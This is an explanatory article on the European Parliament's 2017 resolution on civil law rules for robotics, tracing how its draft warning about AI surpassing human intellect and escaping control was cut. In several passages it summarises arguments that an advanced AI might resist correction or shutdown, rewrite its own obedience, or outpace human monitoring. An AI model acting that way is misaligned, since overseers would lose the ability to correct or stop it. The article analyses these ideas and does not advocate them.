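# The European Parliament's 2017 resolution on robotics and its warning about AI surpassing human intelligence

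## How the Parliament came to write about robots

*Civil Law Rules on Robotics* is a resolution that the European Parliament, the directly elected assembly of the European Union, adopted on 16 February 2017. The Parliament asked the European Commission, the EU's executive, to propose a law on who pays when a robot causes damage. It attached a code of conduct for engineers and model licences for designers and users of robots. The resolution became widely known for suggesting that the most advanced robots might one day become "electronic persons", themselves responsible for making good any damage they cause. It is also remembered for a warning that artificial intelligence (AI) might outgrow human control, but the full warning appeared only in the first draft, of 31 May 2016. The adopted text kept only the possibility that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity in the long term. Two EU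 advisory bodies later addressed the same subjects, the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC) in May 2017 and the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies (EGE) in March 2018.

### The right to ask for a law

In the EU, the Commission has almost all of the power to propose legislation. The Parliament and the Council, where ministers of the national governments sit, can amend proposals and vote on them. The Parliament can propose legislation itself only in a few areas, and robotics is not one of them. The European Parliament (2026) lists these areas in a fact sheet on its powers: its composition, the election and duties of its members, temporary committees of inquiry and the office of the Ombudsman.

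The Parliament's right to request proposals from the Commission comes from Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), one of the two treaties on which the Union is based. Under the article, as printed in EUR-Lex's *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2016), the Parliament may request "any appropriate proposal" if a majority of all its members agree, not just a majority of those voting. In 2017 the Parliament had 751 seats, so a request needed 376 votes, and an absence had the same effect as a vote against. The Commission may decline, but it must tell the Parliament why.

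Under an agreement between the two institutions, the Commission has three months to reply to the request, as Ridley (2021) explains in *The European Parliament as legislator*. If it accepts, it must present a proposal within a year or include one in its work programme for the following year. If it refuses, it must give detailed reasons, including an analysis of possible alternatives. Ridley adds that such requests are rare, partly because the required majority is hard to reach and partly because members fear that frequent use would make them less effective.

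In a later resolution, the European Parliament complained that most of the requests it had made since 2011 had led to no appropriate proposal until 2019, and that the Commission generally missed its deadlines. The Parliament is an interested party, but its robotics request falls within that period. The Commission still decides whether to propose anything, although the Parliament approved a revised agreement with it on 11 March 2026, as Wahl reports in *New Parliament-Commission Framework Agreement*. The Parliament counts better follow-up to its Article 225 requests among the gains from that agreement.

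### Recitals and operative paragraphs

A resolution of this kind opens with recitals, lettered clauses that begin with "whereas" and give the reasons for acting. Numbered operative paragraphs follow, each beginning with a verb, in which the Parliament states a position or makes a request. The European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), the version that the Legal Affairs Committee sent to the full Parliament, has recitals lettered A to AI, paragraphs numbered 1 to 68, and an annex that sets out what the requested law should contain.

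The verbs in the resolution differ in how far they commit the Parliament. In paragraph 54 it "notes" how one form of liability works, which commits it to little. In paragraph 49 it takes a position by saying that it "considers" liability for robots a crucial issue that needs attention at EU level. In paragraph 65 it "requests", on the basis of Article 225, a proposal for a directive, a type of EU law that each member state must write into its national law. Only the request obliges the Commission to give reasons if it declines.

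None of these clauses binds anyone outside the Parliament, but they differ in the action they can prompt. The Commission can ignore a recital without breaching any duty. Members still fight over recitals because they put the Parliament's view of a problem on record and politicians can cite them later. The warning about AI surpassing human intelligence was a recital in the first draft, and the part that survived was still a recital in the adopted text. On its own, it did not include a request for action. Readers have to look to the numbered paragraphs to see whether the Parliament wanted action on the danger.

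### The working group of 2015

The resolution grew out of legal research rather than alarm about machine intelligence. Mady Delvaux was its rapporteur, the member who drafts a text for a committee and steers it to the vote. A Luxembourg Socialist, she had been a language teacher and a government minister before entering the Parliament in 2014. In an interview with the legal scholar Yueh-Hsuan Weng (2016), *A European perspective on robot law*, she traced the work to a workshop in autumn 2014, where she learned of RoboLaw, a Commission-funded project whose researchers had just finished guidelines on regulating robotics. She said their results "laid the cornerstone of our work".

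On 20 January 2015 the Committee on Legal Affairs set up a working group on legal questions related to robotics and AI, chaired by Delvaux. Its members came from that committee and three others: Industry, Research and Energy; Internal Market and Consumer Protection; and Employment and Social Affairs. Every political group had a representative, according to EuropaWire (2015), and the working group was due to run for at least a year. It was set up to hear experts and help prepare civil law rules, but it could not adopt anything itself.

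The Legal Affairs committee took up AI partly because the Parliament's internal rules make it responsible for civil and commercial law, company law, intellectual property and "ethical questions related to new technologies". The committee cited this list in the explanatory statement to its report and argued that robotics touched every item on it. Its second argument was about the internal market. Member states were beginning to write their own rules, and a robot maker selling across borders would have to meet all of them.

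Delvaux's public reasons were practical. In the interview EuropaWire carried in April 2015, she named technical standards, liability, personal data and hacking. She said existing EU law on machinery covered speed and some technical parameters but not "the machine's intelligence". She expected the work to range from vacuum cleaners and surgical robots to drones and cars, and called humanoid robots "our last concern". Delvaux (2015), in *EU robotics rules*, also warned that without a European legal framework, robots from outside the EU would "invade" the market, and named the United States, China, Korea and Japan as countries with very ambitious projects. The group left out military robots, which is why the title refers to civil law rules.

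### Who pays for damage

Civil liability is the duty to compensate someone for harm. It differs from criminal liability, where the state punishes an offender. Civil liability can arise when one party breaks a contract, or outside any contract, as when a car hits a pedestrian.

In most European legal systems, liability for harm outside a contract depends by default on fault. Under this rule, a woman whose household robot knocks her over and breaks her wrist must show that somebody, perhaps the manufacturer or the person who maintained the robot, failed to take proper care, and that this failure caused the fall. Under strict liability, she needs to prove only the damage and its cause, and the defendant pays even if he was careful. Lawmakers tend to use strict liability for activities that stay dangerous however carefully people carry them out, and for cases where the victim has little chance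 of finding out what went wrong.

When the Parliament wrote, the EU's main law in this field was Council Directive 85/374/EEC, the Product Liability Directive of 1985. It makes producers strictly liable for defective products, but the injured person must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect in view of all the circumstances, including when the producer put it into circulation. Producers have several defences. They are not liable if the defect probably did not exist when they put the product into circulation or, unless a member state has removed this defence, if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time.

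These points are harder to settle when a robot can learn. If the household robot picked up its clumsy movement in the woman's kitchen, months after the sale, it is unclear whether it was defective when it left the factory, or how she would prove it. The Legal Affairs Committee concluded in its report that the existing rules "will not suffice" where a robot takes autonomous decisions, because they would not make it possible to identify who has to pay.

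That conclusion goes further than the committee's own premises. A few recitals earlier, it had acknowledged that product liability applies to damage caused by robots and that manufacturers, operators, owners or users could be strictly liable. It also described the 1985 Directive as covering only "manufacturing defects", although the Directive's test of expected safety also covers bad design and poor instructions. The better case for reform was that someone harmed by a machine whose behaviour changes with experience may be legally entitled to compensation but have no practical way to prove it. The committee left the choice of remedy open, asking the Commission to evaluate whether to use strict liability or what it called a risk management approach, under which the person best able to minimise a risk and deal with its effects is liable, regardless of who was negligent.

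### The debate about superintelligence, 2014–2016

While the lawyers discussed accidents, newspapers had begun to cover a separate argument about the long-term future of AI. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about a hypothetical AI that exceeds human intellectual ability in nearly all fields. He argued that such a system would resist correction if its goals differed from ours, because a machine can reach almost any goal more easily if it stays switched on and gathers resources. He also argued that people might get only one chance to set the goals right. In January 2015, the same month the Legal Affairs Committee created its working group, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and many leading AI researchers signed it. The two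 discussions overlapped, since the list of research priorities published with the letter included both liability for self-driving cars and control over very capable future systems. Many specialists thought the long-term fear was a distraction. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, compared it in 2015 to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In March 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, well before most experts had expected a machine to do so. Delvaux did not mention the long-term argument when she explained the working group's purpose in 2015, but her draft, which appeared less than three months after the match, included the warning about AI surpassing human intelligence.

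### From the draft to the vote

The text went through three versions. Delvaux wrote the draft report, the Legal Affairs Committee amended it to produce the committee report, and the whole Parliament adopted the final version as a resolution.

- 20 January 2015: the Legal Affairs Committee sets up the working group.
- 31 May 2016: Delvaux's draft report appears, under the title European Parliament's *Draft report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules* (2016) on Robotics.
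- 27 September 2016: the working group holds its last meeting, having also met on 3 March and 16 June, according to the European Parliament's *Working Group on Robotics and Artificial Intelligence* page.
- 10 November 2016: the Transport Committee adopts its opinion on the draft by 22 votes to 5. The opinion of the Civil Liberties Committee bears the date 23 November.
- 12 January 2017: the Legal Affairs Committee adopts the committee report, which it tables for the full house on 27 January.
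- 16 February 2017: the Parliament adopts the resolution.

This was slower than Delvaux had planned. In July 2016 she told Weng she expected the committee vote at the end of October and the final vote in January. By then many people were working on the text. Parltrack, a website that compiles the Parliament's records, lists six committees that sent opinions, including those for the environment, employment and industry. It also lists five shadow rapporteurs, members the other political groups appoint to follow a text and negotiate changes to it. They came from the centre-right, the conservatives, the liberals, the Greens and a Eurosceptic group. A sentence in the draft therefore had to go through several rounds of negotiation to reach the resolution.

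### Two advisory bodies

The EESC and the EGE both give advice that no one has to follow, but they differ in almost everything else.

The Treaty of Rome created the EESC in 1957 to represent organised interests. It had 350 members in 2017. The Council appoints them for five-year terms from nominations by the national governments. They sit in three groups, for employers, workers and other parts of civil society such as consumers, farmers and environmental associations. The Commission, the Council and the Parliament must consult the committee before they legislate on subjects listed in the treaties. It may also issue opinions on its own initiative. An EESC opinion records what these interests agreed on, or at least what a majority voted for, and its influence depends on whether the lawmaking institutions find it useful.

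The EGE is a small panel of experts. The Commission created its predecessor in 1991 to advise on the ethics of biotechnology, and later widened the task to science and new technologies in general. The treaties do not establish the group, and the Commission sets its mandate by decision. The last such decision before these events, in May 2016, provided for up to 15 members. They serve in a personal capacity and come from the natural and social sciences, law and philosophy. The group represents no constituency, and any influence it has comes from its members' standing and its direct access to the Commission. In November 2016, the Parliament's Civil Liberties Committee had already written, in an opinion printed with the committee report, that the group "could eventually play a role" in defining ethical guidelines for AI.

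## The warning in the 2016 draft and how it was cut

The European Parliament issued Mady Delvaux's draft report of 31 May 2016 for its Legal Affairs Committee to amend. The draft opened with the benefits of robots and then turned to concerns about them. Recital D described potential savings and safer work in the near term, and the prospect of "virtually unbounded prosperity" later. Recitals E to H covered lost jobs and strained social security, robots that malfunction or are hacked, personal data, and the dignity of people cared for by machines. Recital I raised the last concern, the survival of the human species.

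### What recital I claimed

In Recital I, Delvaux wrote that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity "within the space of a few decades". She warned that if people had not prepared for this, they could find it harder to control their own creation and, as a result, perhaps also to decide their own future and secure "the survival of the species".

A few decades from 2016 means roughly the 2040s or 2050s. Delvaux cited no source for this date. In a survey of AI researchers that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013, the median respondent gave even odds of human-level machine intelligence by some point between 2040 and 2050. Respondents expected superintelligence within about thirty years after that. Delvaux's date for machines surpassing people was therefore earlier than the survey suggested, but still within the range that specialists took seriously. She also hedged the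 warning with "a possibility", two uses of "could" and a "perhaps".

The phrase "if not prepared for" makes the warning conditional. Delvaux presented the loss of control as something that could happen if machines became cleverer than people and people had done nothing beforehand, not as an inevitable result of machines becoming cleverer. Read this way, the recital is an argument for starting work early, though it does not say what the preparation should be or who should do it.

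After the condition, the sentence moves from control to destiny to survival, and these later steps are fairly easy to follow. If people cannot direct or stop a system more capable than they are, its behaviour may determine parts of the future that they would otherwise have decided themselves. They can then no longer guarantee the survival of their species, even if nothing sets out to harm it. Delvaux claimed that people might lose the means to ensure their survival, which is weaker and easier to defend than a prediction that machines would kill them.

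The warning's weak point is that Delvaux gave no reason why superior intelligence would lead to a loss of control. A chess program outplays every human being and still stops when its owner switches it off. The conclusion requires a further premise about what the system is trying to do. Bostrom had supplied one in *Superintelligence*, where he argued that a machine has reason to stay switched on whatever its goal is. The British mathematician I. J. Good had identified control as the difficulty even earlier. In 1965 he wrote that the first "ultraintelligent" machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. None of this appears in the draft. Delvaux's explanatory statement covers liability, standards, data protection, care robots and employment, but does not mention the warning.

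The recital also had little connection to the law she was asking for. In paragraph 25 she requested legislation on the legal questions foreseeable "in the next 10-15 years", while the warning concerned the next few decades. She partly addressed this gap in the same paragraph by asking the Commission to propose an update once it became possible to build robots with more autonomy than anyone could reasonably predict in 2016. This was the closest the draft's numbered paragraphs came to a plan for the situation in recital I. The committee later removed the request for an update but kept the horizon of 10 to 15 years.

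### Five amendments to one sentence

Members then proposed changes. The European Parliament's *Amendment 1* (2016), a file dated 26 October 2016, contains amendments 1 to 132, of which 60 to 64 concern recital I. Seven members signed those five. Members can add a short justification under an amendment, but none of the seven did, so one has to infer their reasons from the wording and from what some of them said later.

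Three liberals asked the committee to delete the recital: Marietje Schaake and Matthijs van Miltenburg of the Netherlands, and Kaja Kallas, later prime minister of Estonia. Schaake's name comes first, though people sometimes attribute the deletion to Kallas alone. The three liberals also wanted to remove recital A, in which Delvaux had begun with Frankenstein's monster, Pygmalion and the Golem of Prague. They proposed replacing recital B, which described humankind as standing "on the threshold" of a new era, with a drier sentence about AI lowering the cost of producing and distributing goods and services. Their changes to the introduction consistently removed the drama and kept to economics and fundamental rights.

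Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, wanted to keep the first half of the recital, which said that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity within a few decades. He proposed cutting the condition and the references to the loss of control and the survival of the species. The English text of his amendment breaks off after "in a manner", possibly because of a slip in translation from his German. Voss did not change the timeframe, so he evidently objected to the consequences Delvaux drew rather than to her forecast.

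Angel Dzhambazki, a Bulgarian nationalist who sat with the European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR), kept the whole chain but changed the condition from "if not prepared for" to "if not closely monitored". He also added that the challenge to control might come "at some future point". The new condition is significantly different because people can prepare for a system before it is built but can only monitor one that exists. Monitoring also helps only if people can understand what they see and act on it in time, which they might be unable to do if the system were more intelligent than they are. However, an authority can be told to monitor a system, whereas Delvaux's sentence didn't say what preparation would involve.

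Notis Marias, a Greek member of the same group, inserted the words "to some degree" into the warning that AI might surpass human capacity. He may have meant to soften it, but read literally, the phrase makes the danger more immediate, because by 2016 machines had already surpassed people at some things, including Go. Marias also asked for a new recital recording that scholars such as Stephen Hawking had objected to the development of AI. The committee did not include it, and the final text does not mention Hawking or any other scientist who had warned about AI.

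Delvaux, the rapporteur, proposed the last of the five amendments herself, five months after her draft appeared. She replaced "within the space of a few decades" with "in a long-term perspective" and left the rest of the warning unchanged, including the reference to the survival of the species. Her other changes to the introduction also made it more cautious. She deleted the promise of unbounded prosperity from recital D, and she added to the recital on lost jobs that employment had grown with technology for 200 years and that robotics might create jobs too.

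Three of the five amendments, from a Luxembourg Socialist, a Bulgarian nationalist and a Greek conservative, would have kept the reference to survival. The liberals and one member of the European People's Party (EPP), the centre-right group and the largest in the Parliament, opposed keeping it. These members' positions on the reference did not match their views on regulating robots. When the whole Parliament debated the text, Dzhambazki called a legislative proposal premature, although he had been willing to keep the most alarming sentence in the draft. Voss, who had wanted that sentence shortened, complained that Europe was waiting for regulation while other regions had long been in the fast lane.

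### The committee's version

The shortened warning appears as recital Q of the committee report. The full Parliament adopted it word for word as recital P of its resolution, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017).

| | Draft report, recital I | Committee report, recital Q | Resolution, recital P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the text | 31 May 2016 | 12 January 2017 | 16 February 2017 |
| When it might happen | "within the space of a few decades" | "in the long-term" | "in the long-term" |
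| What might happen | AI could surpass human intellectual capacity | Same | Same |
| Condition | "if not prepared for" | None | None |
| Consequence | A challenge to control, and perhaps to humanity's destiny and survival | None | None |

The Legal Affairs Committee therefore made the cut between 26 October 2016 and the vote on 12 January 2017. The passage about the survival of the species is sometimes quoted as the Parliament's view, but it comes from Delvaux's draft. The two versions are easy to confuse because they open with the same words and the documents share a title and a procedure number.

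Committees seldom vote on every rival amendment separately. The rapporteur usually negotiates a compromise with the shadow rapporteurs, and if it passes, the committee does not vote on the amendments it covers. Recital Q looks like such a compromise, because it ends where Voss wanted it to end and its timeframe is close to the one Delvaux had proposed. If it was one, Delvaux gave up the passage on consequences, Voss gave up the timeframe of "a few decades", and the liberals accepted that the sentence would stay in some form.

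The compromise produced a poor sentence. The members kept "ultimately" from the draft and added "in the long-term", so the recital places the event in the distant future twice. It is also hard to tell which of the Parliament's requests the recital is meant to support. The draft explained why it might matter that machines could overtake people, but the committee report mentions only the possibility, between a recital on human dignity and one on automated decisions, and a reader could as easily take it for good news.

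Schaake, Kallas and van Miltenburg proposed deleting the whole warning, and they had a reasonable case. The subject was civil liability, the draft offered no evidence for the forecast, and nothing in the requested directive depended on it. There was also a reasonable case for keeping the warning. A legislature that asks for rules on machines that learn and act independently might sensibly record where such machines could lead, and Delvaux's claim was conditional and hedged in several places. The members chose a compromise that neither argument supports. They kept the forecast, which was the hardest part of the sentence to substantiate, and removed the explanation of why anyone should prepare.

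The committee adopted its report by 17 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. According to the list of members present printed with the report, only two of the seven people who had tried to amend recital I, Delvaux and Dzhambazki, attended the final vote. Schaake, Kallas, van Miltenburg and Voss are not on the list. Any member of the Parliament may table amendments in a committee, even without a seat on it, and the groups' negotiators settle the wording. Because the vote was on the whole report, it does not show how many members cared about the recital.

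### The rest of the far future

The committee also cut the draft's promise of "virtually unbounded prosperity", with less disagreement than over Recital I. Delvaux, Marias and Dzhambazki each proposed to drop it. Eleftherios Synadinos, a Greek member elected on the list of the far-right Golden Dawn party, wanted to qualify it as likely "in theory". Therese Comodini Cachia, a Maltese lawyer and the EPP's shadow rapporteur, left it in place and only tidied the grammar earlier in the recital that contained it. By January the committee had removed both the extreme hope and the extreme fear in Delvaux's draft, which suggests that members were taking out speculation in general as well as answering complaints about alarmism.

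The committee also removed a reference to machine consciousness. Recital L of Delvaux's draft concerned the Laws of Robotics that the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov invented in the 1940s, under which a robot may not injure a human being, must obey orders, and must protect itself when the other rules allow. Delvaux wrote that people should regard these laws as addressed to designers, producers and operators "until such time, if ever" that robots became self-aware, because nobody can convert the laws into machine code. This implied that the laws might one day apply to self-aware robots themselves. Synadinos wanted to delete the whole recital. Comodini Cachia and her Polish colleague Michał Boni proposed dropping only the reference to self-awareness and mentioning robots with built-in autonomy and the ability to learn. The committee adopted the substance of their proposal, and its version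 addresses the laws to the people who make and run robots, with no exception for future conscious machines.

Dzhambazki proposed a new recital on the long-term trend towards autonomous machines "with the capacity to think and make decisions independently", which he said raised a variety of concerns about society as a whole. The committee accepted the recital but changed "think" to "be trained", and the plenary kept it as recital G. The resolution therefore expresses a long-term concern about autonomous machines, though in more general terms than the recital about surpassing human intellect.

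The committee left Delvaux's opening, with its reference to Frankenstein's monster, unchanged. Schaake, Kallas, van Miltenburg and Synadinos had asked for the reference to be removed, and Dzhambazki had wanted to add that people had feared intelligent machines as well as fantasised about them. The final text therefore keeps the allusion to a monster that turned on its maker but omits the one sentence in which Delvaux had stated the underlying worry plainly.

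### Fear of robots

In October 2016, while members were amending the draft, the Parliament published *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics*, a study the committee had commissioned from the French legal scholar Nathalie Nevejans. Most of the study was a legal critique of the draft, especially of the proposal for electronic persons. Nevejans also argued that Western publics had inherited a fear of losing control over their creations from old stories such as that of the Golem. She argued that this fear could hold back the European robotics industry and that people in East Asia largely did not share it.

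Her point about culture may well be correct, and it is a reason not to open a legal text with Frankenstein, but it does not settle whether recital I was true. A fear can come from a legend and still concern something real, and the researchers who signed the open letter of January 2015 had reasons unrelated to the Golem. Refuting the recital would require showing that machines are unlikely to surpass human intellect within the period Delvaux gave, or that people would keep control if they did. Neither argument appears in the amendments, and the members who disliked the passage tended to object to its tone.

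They did so again on 15 February 2017, when the plenary debated the committee report. The verbatim record, the European Parliament's *A robotikára vonatkozó polgári jogi szabályok (vita)* (2017), gives each speech in its original language. Kallas, who wrote the industry committee's opinion, told the chamber that books and films were good for starting emotional discussions but a bad basis for decisions. She said anyone who thought of robots in terms of *Star Wars* or *The Terminator* would get them wrong. Dita Charanzová, a Czech liberal speaking for the internal market committee, criticised "the fears raised in the report" and asked legislators to "keep our vision closer to the ground". Their Swedish colleague Jasenko Selimovic supported the report for the liberal group, though he had found it "sometimes fearful". Arne Gericke, a German in the ECR group, held up a pulp novel next to the report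 and said the only difference was that the report was meant to become law.

The passage about survival had been removed a month earlier, and these speakers mostly criticised what remained, including the material on jobs, the electronic persons and the opening about monsters. Two members nevertheless took up the idea in recital Q. Laura Ferrara of the Italian Five Star Movement said that the possibility of AI surpassing human intelligence called for ethical reflection that the Parliament could not avoid, and then spoke about bionic implants, military drones and the choices a driverless car might face in an accident. Gilles Lebreton of the French National Front, a member of the Legal Affairs Committee, went further than Delvaux ever had, saying that the intelligence of robots *would* exceed human intellectual capacity in the near future. The remedies he proposed were mild by comparison. He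 wanted compulsory insurance, a guarantee fund, and ethical principles such as respect for privacy and human freedom.

Karima Delli, a French Green, came closest to raising the worry that had been cut from the text, although she was talking about transport. She asked how anyone could be sure that a human could take back control at the first sign of trouble, and called for Parliament to put the precautionary principle at the centre of its work.

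Carlos Moedas, who was responsible for research and represented the Commission in the debate, said robots would free people for creative and social work, where machines "cannot and will never replace us". This flatly denied the possibility raised in recital Q, at least for those kinds of work, and he gave no argument for it. Later in the debate he described a test in which medical experts and machines examined the same scans for lung cancer. By his account, the machines did 50 per cent better than the doctors and missed no cancers, while the experts missed 7 per cent. He concluded that machines would be very good at this one task, but that doctors would still relate it to the rest of the body, which machines would "never" be able to do. His example showed a machine outdoing specialists at work that takes years to learn, and gave no reason to think the advance would stop there.

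Delvaux did not defend the original warning in her opening speech. She began by saying that robots were not science fiction but already on the market, and that nobody was proposing to treat them as human beings. In *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, an English summary of the debate for *The Parliament Magazine*, Kalogeraki (2017) writes that she called the report "not technophobic" and asked for regulation "without excess". The fear she did discuss was of losing work. She said she heard great anxiety among her fellow citizens and thought politicians should take it seriously. In her closing remarks she added that she could not ignore these fears and did not have the arrogance to tell people they were unjustified. This defence rested on public fear rather than on the danger she had described in recital I, which gave her opponents less to dispute.

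Virginie Rozière, a French member speaking for the Socialists, quoted Elon Musk to show that people who understood technology took the report's questions seriously. She chose a remark from two days earlier, in which he predicted that robots would do more and more tasks better than people and that some kind of universal income would become necessary. She did not mention his warnings about the dangers of AI, the subject he was best known for in this field.

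### The robot tax and the basic income

Well before the debate, the argument about income had come to draw more attention than the argument about survival. Like the warning, it had changed form between the versions.

In paragraph 23 of her draft, Delvaux suggested that companies might have to report how much robots and AI contributed to their results, for the purposes of taxation and social security contributions. Under the annex, they would have to disclose the number of "smart robots" they used, what they had saved in social security contributions by using machines in place of staff, and what share of their revenue came from robotics and AI. The draft contained no tax on robots. In paragraph 23 she also said that all member states should seriously consider a general basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work.

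The committee dropped the disclosure rules from the annex and reduced the basic income to one possible subject of "an inclusive debate" on new employment models and on the future of tax and social systems. But it added a stronger proposal to recital K, saying that lawmakers should examine a tax on the work performed by a robot, or a fee for using and maintaining one, to pay for the support and retraining of people who had lost their jobs. This explicit "robot tax" proposal, which became associated with Delvaux's report, came almost unchanged from an amendment by Synadinos, a member from the opposite end of the chamber.

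Opinion on basic income did not follow group lines either. Schaake and van Miltenburg, the Dutch liberals who had wanted to delete the warning, had tabled an amendment welcoming a European debate on a universal basic income. Kallas did not sign that one. In plenary she said that a tax on robots would "kill innovation" and drive engineers elsewhere. Boni said it was no time for new taxes and preferred programmes to help workers through the transition. Pavel Svoboda, the Czech Christian Democrat who chaired the Legal Affairs Committee, supported the report but announced that he would vote for changes on basic income and the legal status of robots, because he thought both went too far beyond the foreseeable future. Jiří Pospíšil, another Czech member, thought basic income had nothing to do with civil law.

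Supporters replied that the text asked only for a discussion. Guillaume Balas, a French Socialist, told those afraid of a universal income to read the report, since it obliged nobody to introduce one. Reda (2017), a German Pirate Party member who sat on the Legal Affairs Committee, published the post *Ensuring people’s self-determination in the age of robotics and artificial intelligence* on the day of the debate. It also described the passage as a call for a general discussion while robots continued to displace workers. Dario Tamburrano of the Five Star Movement called the report the most lucid and far-sighted text he had read in the Parliament and hoped the vote would not distort it.

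On 16 February the plenary removed the robot tax and the debate on basic income from the text. Deleting recital K moved each later recital up a letter, so the sentence about AI surpassing human intellect is Q in the committee report but P in the resolution. Paragraph 44 now ended with a request that the Commission analyse different scenarios and their consequences for social security. The Parliament's summary of the resolution, *Civil law rules on robotics*, mentions job trends and the viability of social security systems but not a basic income.

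Published accounts disagree on the final vote. In that summary, the resolution passed by 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions. The news agency Agence Europe reported 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions. The difference is too large for a few late corrections to explain, but the request needed 376 votes, so either count was enough.

Some members who voted for the resolution still saw it in the broad terms of the first draft. In the explanations of vote, which the European Parliament (2017) published with the record of that day's sitting, the Latvian Social Democrat Andrejs Mamikins called it the start of a discussion about "the future of mankind", before turning to liability. After the vote, Delvaux said she was pleased that the plenary had adopted her report, but disappointed that a coalition of the EPP, the liberals and the ECR had refused to consider what robots might do to the job market.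 She thought they had disregarded citizens' concerns by rejecting an open debate on work and income.

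## What the adopted resolution says about human control

The Legal Affairs Committee cut the warning, which was the resolution's only description of what might happen if people could no longer control their machines. The adopted text still contains several provisions about keeping control. Delvaux wrote some of them, and others came from individual members or from the committees that gave opinions. The provisions differ in which machines they cover and in how demanding they are.

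### Control "at all times"

The European Parliament made its broadest statement on human control in paragraph 3, where it says it is essential to "guarantee that humans have control over intelligent machines at all times". This covers AI as well as robots and allows no exceptions. However, the Parliament is only stating a position here and does not ask the Commission, the member states or manufacturers to do anything.

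Delvaux's draft had no equivalent of paragraph 3 among its general principles. The Legal Affairs Committee assembled the paragraph from several sources, some of which can be identified from the six opinions printed with its report. The opening clause, that robots should complement human capabilities and not replace them, is word for word from a passage about jobs in the Industry Committee's opinion, which Kallas drafted. The closing clause, on children, elderly people and people with disabilities becoming attached to robots, resembles a paragraph by the Environment Committee. The control clause in the middle has no exact source in the opinions. The Employment Committee wanted design processes "ensuring human control and the reversibility of robots' operations", and the Civil Liberties Committee wanted robots to obey people and stay under their control, but neither asked for control "at all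 times". Those words may have come from an amendment to the numbered paragraphs or from the talks on a compromise.

Someone in the plenary probably objected to part of the paragraph. Parltrack lists a separate roll-call vote on its second part, and groups usually request such a vote when they want to remove a phrase and keep the rest. Parltrack doesn't specify the words at issue. The paragraph is identical in the committee report and the resolution, so any attempt to remove them failed.

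The Parliament did not explain what it meant by control. Recital AA defines a robot's autonomy as the ability to take decisions and carry them out "independently of external control or influence". Read literally, this conflicts with the requirement that people control robots at all times. The two are consistent only if control means being able to stop or correct a machine that otherwise runs by itself. The Parliament took this view in a later resolution on military and civilian AI. According to Parltrack's summary, a human must at all times have the means to "correct, halt or disable" a system that behaves unexpectedly. The EESC called its own version of the idea human-in-command.

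*Regulating robots* (2019), a commentary by the law firm Clifford Chance, dryly remarks that control at all times is easy "until we don't have control". The remark is fair, because paragraph 3 of the resolution calls for human control at all times without saying how to achieve it.

The Parliament was more specific about particular machines. It adopted the Environment Committee's principle of "supervised autonomy" for surgical robots, under which a human surgeon always makes the initial plan and the final decision to carry it out. It also took a paragraph from the Transport Committee on drivers who suddenly have to take over from a self-driving car. The Parliament called their reaction time vitally important and asked the industry and others involved for realistic figures. The phrase "at all times" does not address this difficulty. A driver who needs several seconds to look up and understand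 the road does not control the car during those seconds, even with his hands on the wheel. In paragraph 50 the Parliament added that joint work between people and robots depends on "predictability and directability", meaning that people can foresee what the robot will do and redirect it.

### Obedience and Asimov's laws

The Civil Liberties Committee used the most demanding language about control. It adopted its opinion, which Boni had drafted, on 17 November 2016 by 47 votes to none, with 2 abstentions. The committee wanted "robust conceptual laws or principles" for robots and AI with built-in autonomy, including systems capable of learning by themselves "or even evolving to self-modify". Its two examples were a ban on robots killing or injuring people and a duty for robots to follow human orders and stay under human control.

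Only one of the six opinions mentions self-modification. Self-modification matters because a system that can rewrite its own program may also be able to rewrite the part that makes it obey. The committee that wrote the opinion did not suggest how to prevent this, and it acknowledged that defining and applying such laws would need more research. The Legal Affairs Committee kept the general idea of control but left out self-modifying systems, so the resolution refers only to machines that learn.

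The two examples are shortened versions of Asimov's first two laws. The Civil Liberties Committee omitted the third, on self-protection. That was sensible, since a robot with a duty to survive has some reason to resist being switched off, even though Asimov ranked obedience higher. But the committee also omitted the ranking, so the opinion does not settle which of the two rules a robot should break if its owner orders it to hurt someone.

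The Parliament kept Delvaux's reasoning in recital T of the resolution, which addresses Asimov's laws to the people who make and run robots because nobody can turn the laws into machine code. A programmer can make a robot arm stop when a sensor registers too much pressure, but can't write a comparable instruction for "harm", because what counts as harm depends on the circumstances. A surgeon, for example, cuts a patient to heal him. Asimov built his plots on such difficulties. In "Runaround", the story the Parliament cites, a robot on Mercury receives a casually worded order to fetch selenium from a dangerous pool. Its duty to obey and its duty to protect itself balance out, so it runs in circles around the pool.

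An engineer can understand an instruction not to injure people, and a court can judge whether she took enough care, so addressing the laws to people suits a text about civil liability. But it does not help make a machine follow such a rule, which is what would matter if the machine could act faster or more cleverly than its makers.

The Parliament's footnote to recital T also includes a law that the science-fiction writer Asimov added much later, under which a robot may not harm humanity or, by inaction, allow humanity to come to harm. After the committee cut the warning, this law was the text's only reference to harm to humanity as a whole.

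### Checking a machine's decisions

Recital Q of the resolution concerns businesses, internet users and public authorities whose final decisions depend on an algorithm, as when a bank employee refuses a loan because a program has given the applicant a low score. It calls for safeguards and "the possibility of human control and verification" in the process. This is less than paragraph 3 requires, because a person only has to be able to intervene. Max Andersson, a Swedish Green and his group's shadow rapporteur, wrote the recital, and the committee accepted it word for word. The European Parliament's published file of amendments shows that he placed it directly after the warning about AI surpassing human intellect. It has the same position in the resolution, so a reader could mistake it for the Parliament's answer to that possibility.

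Verification helps only if the person checking can judge the decision. A bank employee can compare a score with the applicant's file, but a system that is better at its task than any human is harder to check. In its second game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move that professional commentators at first took for a mistake, and it went on to win. A human supervisor with a veto might well have blocked the move.

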